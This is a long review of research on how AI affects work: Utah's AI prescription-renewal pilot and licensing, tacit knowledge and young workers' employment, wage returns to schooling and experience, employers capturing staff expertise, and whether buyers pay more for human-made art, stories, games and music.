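In spring 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the renewal pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions. Their chair, family doctor Alan Smith, said that when he sees patients after six months, their health has often changed. A renewal gives a doctor a chance to notice such changes. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no medical practice to protect, also urged Utah to suspend the program.

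But the comparison with a careful doctor may be too generous to current practice. Doctronic's proposal to the state points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. It also says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking her medicine, and a rule that prevents AI's mistakes doesn't help her.

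Licensing rules also keep out people who could do the work. Pharmacists are trained in the safe use of drugs but generally can't renew prescriptions, according to Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. In recent years, Utah has given some of them, along with nurse practitioners and others, more authority to prescribe. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time."

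Research on licensing gives the skeptics some support. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but better quality in only two of 12. Those studies compared stricter and looser rules for human workers, so they don't show what happens when the alternative to a licensed worker is a machine.

Utah doctors' motives are only partly financial. Stanford HAI notes that prescribers aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, so they would lose little income if AI handled those. But they could lose paid visits, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, foresees each doctor managing thousands more patients. The board also complained that nobody had consulted it. The state included board members when it developed the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

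The argument that the rule protects patients is strongest for drugs that need blood tests and weakest for mild acne, where treatments are low-risk and patients can see whether they work. About three months into the renewal pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. How often the AI agrees with doctors can't show whether the rule protects patients, because that measure treats the doctor's decision as correct. A fair test would compare hospital visits and missed doses among similar patients who renewed through AI, through a doctor, or not at all.

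### Have licensed occupations lost less work?

There is little direct evidence that licenses protect workers from AI. Demand fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared in freelance writing and graphic design, which don't require a license, but licensed work also differs in other ways. Its mistakes tend to be more serious, and it tends to require more tacit knowledge and in-person contact. AI would probably have replaced more copywriting than surgery even if surgeons needed no license.

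A better comparison would hold the task constant. Researchers could track how many hours of therapy people buy in Illinois and in a similar state without such a law. In accounting, they could compare junior auditors, whose work leads to a partner's legally required signature, with company staff who do similar checks that need no signature by law. If sign-off rules protect only the work of the people who sign, junior auditors should lose about as much work as the company staff, while partners lose little.

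Changes in the law could provide more comparisons. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, which could give AI a way to enter the profession.

Before Utah's waiver, AI could not legally complete any prescription renewals. Under the waiver, it completed about a quarter of the requests, although doctors still had to approve them for at least the first seven months. The law was therefore a barrier, but not the only one. AI may not have completed the other requests because of cautious rules for involving a doctor, outdated prescriptions or patients who gave up halfway. The pilot is also too small to affect doctors' employment. Even if each of the 2,317 requests would have taken a doctor ten minutes, the total is about 386 hours, or less than ten weeks of work for one person.

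## Does tacit knowledge still protect experienced workers?

The Utah doctors who opposed AI renewals argued that a patient's health often changes between visits. An experienced doctor can list some of the signs she looks for, such as weight loss or swollen ankles. She may also sense that a patient is unwell without being able to say how. If AI can't learn that kind of judgment, having it may protect her work even where the law doesn't.

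### More than we can tell

Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell applies to many everyday skills. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you can't list the measurements that distinguish it from others. A baker can tell an apprentice to knead dough until it is elastic, but the apprentice has to learn by touch what that means. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, notes that people usually need some tacit knowledge even to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case.

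The economist David Autor had already used this idea in the 2003 study of routine tasks, and in 2014 he named it "Polanyi's paradox." The paradox explains why software could calculate a payroll, which is tedious but easy to spell out, long before it could recognize a face, which a small child does without thinking.

Machine learning can learn skills that people can't explain, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted in 2017. If an insurer gives a program 100,000 old claims, each labelled as honest or fraudulent, it may find the pattern that makes an experienced adjuster suspicious, even if she can't describe it. Tacit knowledge therefore protects workers much less than it used to. It now matters more whether their work leaves records that a machine can learn from.

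### Know-how that leaves no record

The adjuster's decisions and their outcomes are on file, but she may also know that a certain garage owner inflates his estimates and backs down if she phones instead of writing. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) gives similar examples of knowledge specific to one firm: its clients, its old computer systems, its regulator's habits and the reasons for a decision made in 2019. An AI company can learn what thousands of firms have in common, but it can't learn these details from its other customers.

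Much of this knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. The adjuster could tell a colleague about the garage in one sentence, but nobody has asked. *Hivemind* (2026) reviews research on why such knowledge goes unshared. Some people hide what they know, but more often they are too busy to explain it or lack the casual conversations in which it would come up. Such knowledge gives her little protection, because an AI system that reads her email and transcribes her calls could learn about the garage without taking any of her time.

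Local knowledge is also worth less elsewhere. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) cites a study of heart surgeons whose performance depended partly on the hospital where they operated. An adjuster who knows every garage in one city loses that advantage if her employer closes its office there. Local knowledge can also go out of date. When a company replaces an old billing system, the only programmer who understood it loses that advantage too.

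### What the payroll records show

If AI replaces what people learn at school more easily than what they learn on the job, newcomers should suffer before experienced workers do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

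Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. There was also no sign of mass job loss. Total employment in the sample rose 6%, and it grew 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

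Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young people in occupations highly exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in occupations with little exposure. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares.

The age gap is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it appears, because the change came through hiring. A company that wants a smaller team can stop recruiting and avoid the cost and ill feeling of layoffs. Its current staff would then keep their jobs even if their experience were worth nothing. To test the value of experience, researchers would need to track how veterans fare when they apply for exposed jobs at new firms. In the payroll data, starting pay in exposed jobs rose modestly faster for older recruits, a hint that employers still value experience.

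### Where young workers lost ground

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over to the AI or work on it with the AI. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one standard deviation (a typical spread) increase in each kind of use across occupations. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

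| Age | More use that replaces tasks | More use that complements workers |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | **−9.8** | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | **−3.6** | +1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | **+2.4** |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The study's strongest evidence that AI is involved is that young workers were hurt most where people hand their tasks to Claude. A general slump in office work could also hurt young people, but there is no obvious reason for it to follow that pattern. Young workers in exposed occupations also lost the most ground in the states that use Claude most. However, Claude's users aren't typical of all workers, and someone handing Claude a task doesn't show that an employer bought less labor.

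The evidence on tacit knowledge is weaker. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, separately rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on codified and tacit knowledge, using a scale from 1 to 10. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After the researchers controlled for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the codified pattern was no longer statistically significant, but the tacit pattern remained.

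The scores depend heavily on the instructions the researchers gave the model. Those instructions listed medicine, law and programming as codified, and customer service, negotiation and creative thinking as tacit. Yet surgeons and trial lawyers learn a great deal by practice, and young people have lost ground in customer service, supposedly a tacit field. The index seems to measure how far a job depends on formal education or on dealing with people, rather than whether its know-how has left a record.

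### How far to trust the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. Accounting for education changes the results most. In their regressions, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates shrinks the difference to 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic damaged students' education, because the control then removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, the control removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

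The trends also began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, gaining 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points, not statistically different from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where, in the survey, young people's employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations.

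Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. ADP's sample also overrepresents workers in finance and professional services. If young people who can't get jobs at these firms find similar jobs elsewhere, the national loss is smaller than 19%.

Comparisons within the same firm have become less certain too. In 2025 the researchers estimated a fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With improved data and the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate is now about 5% and no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%.

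### Interest rates, remote work and contrary studies

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening after rates came down and hardly changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies.

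Remote work may also give firms a reason to hire people who already know the job, because new employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data, the apparent effect of AI grew after they accounted for remote work. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, or from how each team identified junior workers.

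Other studies find little or no effect on workers as a whole. SIEPR reports that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots to official records and found no effect on average earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. Both results are compatible with a loss confined to the young, who make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. But Catrinescu notes that the OECD looked specifically at young people's difficulties and concluded that the role of language models "appears to be limited."

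AI probably explains little of the early decline, because the models of 2022 and 2023 could do much less than later ones. SIEPR notes that with extra controls, the fall in entry-level employment doesn't become noticeable until 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause. The case for an AI effect is strongest since 2024 and in office industries such as finance, where the payroll data and the national survey agree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that no single study settles the question.

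### What a year of school or work is worth

Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked instead at wages, to test whether employers now pay less for schooling and more for experience. They used about 656,000 responses to a US government survey from 2018 to June 2026, and compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release.

They measure pay differences in log points. The gap between two wages in log points is 100 times the natural logarithm of their ratio. For small gaps, one log point is almost the same as 1%. Economists use log points because successive changes can be added together, whereas two successive raises of 10% come to 21%.

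Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in exposed occupations, so four years of college was associated with 30 log points, or 35%, more pay. The return to a year of schooling has since fallen by 0.55 log points relative to unexposed occupations, which reduces the gain from four years of college to about 32%.

How much the value of another year of experience has changed depends on how much experience a worker already has. Three years after leaving school, another year is worth 0.26 log points more than before. At 15 years there is no clear change, and at 25 years another year is worth 0.12 log points less. The estimated change turns negative at about 18 years.

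The turning point at 18 years of experience doesn't mean that people above it lost pay while everyone below it gained. The last column below shows the estimated change in total pay for someone with 16 years of schooling, compared with what they would have earned if pay had followed the trend in unexposed occupations. The figure at 15 years is a published estimate, and the others follow from the published curve.

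| Years since leaving school | Change in the value of one more year (log points) | Change in a graduate's pay (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.1 |
| 15 | No clear change | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | −5.6 |

By these estimates, graduates lost pay at every career stage, but those in mid-career lost the least. The protection from experience seems to grow for almost two decades and then shrink, so someone close to retirement may have lost as much as someone just starting. This complicates the payroll results, in which the oldest workers kept their jobs, because they may have kept them on worse terms.

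To explain the pattern, Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat a worker's codified knowledge and AI's as one pool. If she has 10 units and AI adds another 10, learning one more unit enlarges the pool by 5% instead of 10%, so schooling pays less. In their model, judgment is separate from this pool and becomes more valuable as the pool grows, because someone has to decide how to use the knowledge. But part of experience is familiarity with old tools and routines, which AI can make useless. People build judgment fastest early in their careers, so the gain from judgment is larger than the loss from outdated skills at first and smaller later.

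The late-career result is less certain than the early-career one. The value of experience at 25 years may already have been changing before ChatGPT, and more flexible curves put the turning point in different places. The early-career gain is much weaker with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. It could also come from selection. If employers now hire only the most promising graduates, young workers' pay will rise faster even if they learn nothing extra from a year of experience.

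The schooling result depends on how researchers treat top earners, because the survey hides their exact pay. This affects about 12% of responses in exposed occupations but under 1% in the others, and the Census Bureau changed its method of hiding pay in 2023. If the researchers take the figures substituted for exact pay at face value, the fall shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. They object that this gives every top earner in a given month the same wage, regardless of education. When they apply the old pay cap to every year, the fall is 0.53. A working paper by Absawy reports a rising education premium in the same survey, and the treatment of top earners may be one reason for the difference.

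### How employers collect know-how

Customer support is the clearest case of AI passing on tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant learned from the conversations of the most successful agents, who never had to explain what they did well. According to SIEPR, productivity rose 15% on average and 30% among novices and less-skilled agents, but didn't improve among highly skilled agents, whose replies got slightly worse. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, adds that less-skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones.

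This makes experience worth less to an employer. Suppose a skilled agent solves three problems an hour for $24 and a novice solves two for $16, so each problem costs $8 either way. If the assistant lifts the novice to 2.6 problems an hour, the novice's cost per problem falls to $6.15. At that rate, the skilled agent's three problems are worth only $18.46, and experience justifies about $2.50 an hour in extra pay instead of $8.

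Employment has fallen among young customer service workers, even though companies should prefer novices by that logic. One likely reason is that the assistant in the study only advised a person, while newer systems such as Klarna's answer simple questions themselves, and novices would have started with those questions. Whether AI helps or hurts beginners may therefore depend on whether it advises them or does their work.

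Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, trace how one decision can become part of a company's software. A support agent rejects the AI's reply to a customer in financial difficulty and writes a better one that grants an approved exception. The company logs both replies, and its quality team turns hers into a model answer that the AI looks up in similar cases. The company can then use the pair of replies to help train the next version of the AI. When the agent leaves, she keeps her skill but loses her stored prompts and examples, while the company keeps the system she helped improve. Once her correction has gone into training, nobody can reliably separate or remove it.

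Some experts write their methods down as "agent skills," which are packages of instructions, examples and scripts that an AI agent follows in a recurring task. Polanyi's limit still applies to the instructions, because an expert can write down only what she can put into words. Her corrections capture more of what she knows, because they show what she does even when she can't say why.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would agree to this. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as rating an employee whose poor results were partly the manager's fault. Software then extracted the know-how from their work, their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated coworkers. Participants were less willing to let AI reuse it than to let human colleagues reuse it, and they worried about being replaced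 and losing control. Those who did allow AI to reuse their material were less likely to release the conversations than the finished work. At a real company, facts like the one about the garage owner would turn up in those conversations.

The experiment was small, and nobody's job was at stake. Employers also don't always give their staff a choice. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a program at Meta that recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. A worker who wants to keep her methods to herself may have to stop using the tools her job now depends on.

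### Who trains the next experts?

Experienced workers built up their tacit knowledge partly by doing junior work. A young lawyer who reads 500 contracts develops a feel for the clauses that cause trouble. If AI reads the contracts, the firm saves her wages now, but in ten years it may have nobody with that feel. Each firm also has a reason to leave training to other firms, because the lawyers it trains can take their skills to a competitor.

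In Ide's economic model, this could slow growth even if no junior jobs disappear. Novices learn by working beside experts, and they pay for the training by accepting low wages because they can't borrow against skills they don't have yet. AI makes their labor less valuable, so the best experts take on fewer of them. In an invented example, six juniors work with an expert whose skill is 100, and four work with one whose skill is 60. If they all become as good as their mentors, the next generation's average skill is 84. If AI lets the better expert manage with three juniors and the other three move to the weaker expert, the average falls to 72, although all ten still have jobs.

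Experts can lose skill too. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

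However, Ide also shows that AI could speed up learning if it saves experts' time. If the better expert in the example can run twice as many projects with three juniors on each, she again trains six. New kinds of work could also create junior positions. But he thinks the early evidence on AI fits a loss of junior positions better than either of these gains.

AI could also do some of the teaching, as the support assistant seemed to. But an agent who writes good replies only when the assistant prompts her hasn't learned the skill. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say there is limited evidence on whether AI changes how much workers learn.

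Firms could also give juniors the work that AI can't do yet and hold them responsible for the results. In Catrinescu's model, a firm has to do this deliberately if it wants to keep producing experts. Demand for juniors in her simulation is lowest in 2027 and then recovers, as AI lets them handle tasks that used to need a senior. The shortage of experts starts in 2032, but the firm loses only 1.5% of its work to it by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on her assumption about how fast AI absorbs tacit knowledge, which nobody has measured. But the delay shows why a manager judged on the next three years might not act.

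Current hiring data are mixed. Catrinescu reports that US postings for entry-level jobs were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were 14.7% higher. But employers also raised their hiring plans for the class of 2026, from a 2.4% decrease in the fall to a 5.6% increase by spring. People with over ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, the largest group, so seniority hasn't protected everyone.

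If AI eventually learns what experts know, the world may need fewer of them, but AI has to learn from somebody. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers helped train early language models. By July 2026, they were posting about 1,400. In programming, AI can partly make up for the lost training data by running its code and checking whether it works. An insurer can't run a similar test of whether an adjuster was right to suspect a garage owner, so it will still need some adjusters who have learned to judge when suspicion is justified.

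## Will buyers pay more for work made by a person?

Even if AI could learn everything an illustrator knows, some of her clients might still want pictures she drew herself. The provenance premium is the extra amount they would pay for her work over AI work of equal quality, so it doesn't include what a client pays her only because AI draws badly.

### Better work, higher ratings and higher prices

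"Buyers prefer human work" can mean that the work is better, that people rate it higher when they know a person made it, or that they pay more for it for that reason. Suppose a gallery sells prints by local artists and prints by AI, and customers are willing to pay these average prices:

| | Customers don't know the source | Customers know the source |
|---|---|---|
| Print by an artist | $20 | $24 |
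| Print by AI | $22 | $21 |

Customers who don't know the source like the AI prints slightly better and will pay $2 more for them. Those who do know will pay $3 more for the artists' prints. The provenance premium is therefore $5, because knowing the source removes the AI prints' $2 advantage and gives the artists' prints a $3 advantage. The gallery could also measure the premium directly by showing the same print to two groups of customers under different labels.

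Asking people what they would pay isn't enough, because they can give a generous answer without spending any money. Researchers can instead have each participant name the most she would pay, then draw a price at random. If the price is within her limit, she has to buy at that price. If it is higher, she keeps her money. She does best to answer honestly, since she could overpay if she names too high a limit or miss a bargain if she names too low a one.

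An auction works the same way if the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. In *Valuing AI Art* (2026), Lane, Pickard, Walker and Heinrich, who also wrote *A Silver Lining?* (2026), planned such auctions for art prints and for mugs with haiku on them. Under the plan, they first discard pictures and poems whose source people can guess. They then match each human item with an AI item for which people would pay about the same without knowing the source. Each participant gets £12 to bid with, and about 250 people take part in each version, enough to detect a difference of roughly 58 pence in the average bid. They predicted lower bids for the AI items, although three of them had written an earlier paper titled "No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production."

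### What a label does to ratings

Most of the evidence concerns ratings. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments in which 27,491 people judged creative writing they believed came from a person, an AI, or both. Believing AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

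*The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers, lists the ways the researchers tried to remove the penalty. They switched between poetry and prose, changed the narrator, gave the AI a name and a life story, and had participants read articles about how sophisticated AI had become. None of these attempts reliably reduced it.

The label seems to affect ratings by changing how authentic readers find a text. Once the researchers accounted for perceived authenticity, the label made almost no further difference. Across six studies in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found that art seems more authentic when it appears to reveal its maker's experiences, emotions and intentions. A love poem by someone who has never loved anybody may therefore seem fake, even if it is well written. But in the writing experiments the same readers judged both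 authenticity and quality, so a reader who disliked a text for some other reason may have rated it lower on both.

An AI label can change how people experience a work as well as how they rate it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes in which listeners imagined fewer stories while hearing music they thought was made by AI, even when a person had composed it.

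The writing experiments ended in June 2024, and readers may have become more used to AI since then, or more tired of it. Lower ratings could also reduce sales. If a 6.2% penalty took a book from 4.5 stars to 4.2, even shoppers who don't care who wrote it might choose another.

### Paying for the end of a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people who give AI lower ratings also pay less for its work. They had GPT-4 write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same text. Half thought Brown had written it, and the other half knew ChatGPT had.

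In one experiment, participants read a story that stopped just as a professor began to answer a student's email. To read the ending, they could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or type for up to six minutes. A randomly drawn price gave them a reason to offer what the ending was worth to them. Participants who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the others did, but they offered only 0.2 cents less. The average offer was about 18 cents. They were also willing to type for almost as long.

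Afterward, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them explained that it was more meaningful, and nearly two thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who saw Brown's name, but offered about the same amount.

The experiment rules out a large premium for this story but not a small one. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. At that rate, the drop in ratings would have reduced the average offer by about 1.3 cents, or 7%, too little for the study to detect reliably. The participants had also read half the story before making an offer, and most people want to know how a story ends. A bookshop customer sees a book's cover before reading any of it, and may never open one by ChatGPT.

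### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether people design better products than AI and whether buyers pay more for products made by people. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, they created a small market with more than 1,600 computer games. Human designers started from a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, another AI sent the same agent a single message asking it to change the game, and couldn't test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

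In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by AI and $0.37 for games designed by amateurs. In the second study, 180 professionals from creative industries designed games, and in the third, new buyers compared those games with AI's.

| Designer | Payment compared with AI's games | Quality rating compared with AI's games | Average length of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
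| Amateurs | 0.31 standard deviations lower | 0.34 lower | 60 words |
| Professionals | 0.16 lower | 0.21 lower | 89 words |
| AI | – | – | 235 words |

Buyers rated AI's games as more creative as well as more polished. This counts against the idea that AI will do the routine work while people supply taste, a sense of what others will like. AI may have scored higher because it had more ideas, since its instructions were much longer. Designers who had watched the AI work made better games afterward, but their games still weren't as good as the AI's.

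Both the amateurs and the professionals lost to AI, although they had expected to win. Amateurs predicted that AI's game would earn 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read AI's idea, before they played the game.

The result may not carry over to a game that takes a studio three years to make. Only 51 of the professionals worked in video games, and three rounds of instructions to an unfamiliar tool leave little room for craft. A buyer who saw only a few games also wouldn't have noticed if hundreds made from the same prompt were much alike. Abel and Johnson point out that AI's stories, as a group, are less creatively varied than people's, so a shop full of them could become boring even if each one was good.

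To measure the premium for human work, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game. Across the studies, AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who the designer was and 6.0 cents when they did. This 0.8-cent shift toward people was not statistically different from zero. Some buyers also learned that their money would go to the human designer, but this made no difference.

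Buyers who were shown labels paid attention to them. For 93% of the games, they could recall whether the designer was a person or AI. Buyers who saw no labels couldn't tell the difference. On average, they gave AI's games a 59% chance of being designed by a person and people's games a 58% chance.

Based on the published figures, the experiment could still have missed a premium of up to about 7 cents, which would be enough to cancel AI's lead. A bigger limitation is that AI wrote the code for every game, and the label in the first study said that the human designer had worked with AI. The experiment therefore tested whether buyers would pay more for a human idea, not for a game made entirely by a person.

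### Pop songs and shared royalties

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, played human and AI songs to 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music in German. Listeners who didn't know the source slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay about the same for either kind. When they learned that AI had composed a song, they liked it less and would pay less for it.

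Pop listeners account for most of this drop, Friedrichsen and colleagues explain in *ProMarket*. In an earlier experiment with 425 people and only electronic dance music, the AI label didn't change ratings. Perhaps pop fans care more about who is singing, while dance music has always sounded machine-made. But these results are based on stated willingness to pay, not sales, so they are weaker evidence than the payments for stories and games.

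Many music listeners can't pay extra for songs made by people, because a streaming subscription costs the same whichever songs they play. Streaming services took in $20.4 billion in 2024 and passed on about 70% of it, roughly $14.3 billion, to artists and their labels in proportion to their share of streams. If AI songs got a tenth of the streams, about $1.4 billion a year would go to whoever released them. Each of those songs could have very few listeners, because the payout depends on their combined streams.

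### How large a premium has to be

A premium saves a person's work only if it covers the extra cost of employing that person. For one of the furniture shop's descriptions, the extra cost is at least $19.45, which no customer would pay. But when many people buy copies of the same work, each has to pay only a small part of the labor cost.

Suppose a novelist needs $50,000 for a year's work and AI can write an equally good novel for almost nothing. She needs a premium of $2.50 a copy if she has 20,000 readers, but $100 if she has 500. Even if every reader valued human authorship equally, their willingness to pay more for it would protect popular novelists and do little for beginners.

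A therapist can't spread her cost this way, because each hour of her time goes to one client. If she charges $120 and software costs $1, a client who chooses her has to value her being human at at least $119 or think she is better at the work.

### Spoons, suitcases and concerts

In 1899, the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a handmade silver spoon with a machine-made copy in a cheaper metal. As Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* explains, he argued that even if people couldn't tell the two apart, they would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which was which. Part of its appeal is that it displays the owner's wealth. A spoon that anybody can afford doesn't do that, so buyers may want the handmade one partly because it costs more.

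Luxury companies seem to see AI in the same way. *Why luxury brands are selling a future without AI* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a holiday campaign by the luggage maker Rimowa, for which more than 30 artists built a miniature world. Each puppet took about 200 hours to make, and each tiny suitcase took three days. Rimowa then released footage of the work so that people would know how much effort it took.

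She also cites a 2025 experiment with AI-generated advertisements. Disclosing the use of AI made people less likely to click on an advertisement for Chanel but made no significant difference for Victoria's Secret. Further experiments suggested that people expect effort from a luxury brand. Clicking is free, though, so the result doesn't show that Chanel would have sold fewer handbags.

Ordinary brands also risk complaints when they use AI. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew a Christmas advertisement after viewers objected to its use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. Customers in such cases pay nothing extra for human work, but the company may still hire people to avoid complaints.

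Sales figures from CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models that architects and game designers use, seem to be strong evidence that buyers pay more for human-made work. Fortune (2026) reports that AI made one in six of the uploaded models, but that these accounted for only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue between June 2025 and May 2026. These shares imply that the average AI-generated model sold for about 42% of the price of the average human-made one.

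These sales involve real money, but the models being sold aren't equal in quality. A game designer may avoid an AI model of a chair because its surfaces are messy and she can't edit it. CGTrader also stocks more than two million models, and those made before AI could do this work may still be selling well. The figures show that these buyers haven't yet switched to AI models, but not how many would object to AI models that were just as good.

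Fine art is even harder to interpret because no two works are alike. In November 2024, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. Buyers at that price pay for a story and for rarity, and a robot's work can offer both, at least while such works are few. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) recounts how artists objected to the use of their work as training data when Christie's held its first auction of AI art in early 2025. A buyer could share their concerns about consent and copyright without thinking human art is better.

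In live performance, the person is part of what the audience pays for. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet people still watch human champions play, and few would pay to watch two programs play the same moves. At a concert, this preference protects the singer's work but not that of the people who wrote her songs, designed the poster or mixed the recording, unless the audience cares about them as well.

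It is also hard to hold quality equal in personal services. Someone who tells a therapist about his divorce may feel better because another person chose to listen. He could count that benefit as part of the treatment's quality or as a reason to pay extra for a human therapist. No blind test could separate the two, since the treatment works partly because he knows who is there. We can learn very little about such work from cheap games and stories.

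### Where people draw the line

Surveys cover far more occupations than payment experiments do. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

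Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Most of the resistance was therefore about performance, especially for jobs such as data entry, and should weaken as AI improves. But for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people thought using AI was wrong however well it worked. Friis and Riley call this moral repugnance and link it to caregiving, emotional labor and spiritual leadership.

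Even when they imagined better and cheaper AI, people did not support automating 42% of occupations, though they considered only a small share of these off-limits. For the rest, they may not have believed in the imagined AI, or may have worried about those who would lose their jobs.

The survey doesn't show what people would buy. A mother may tell a researcher that AI should never look after children and still let a chatbot entertain her son while she cooks. Someone who disapproves of AI therapists may try one late at night, when no human therapist is available. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, people who said they valued human writing more did not offer more money for it, even though only a few cents were at stake. Moral objections to AI clergy may be stronger than a taste for human fiction, but nobody has tested those objections at realistic prices.

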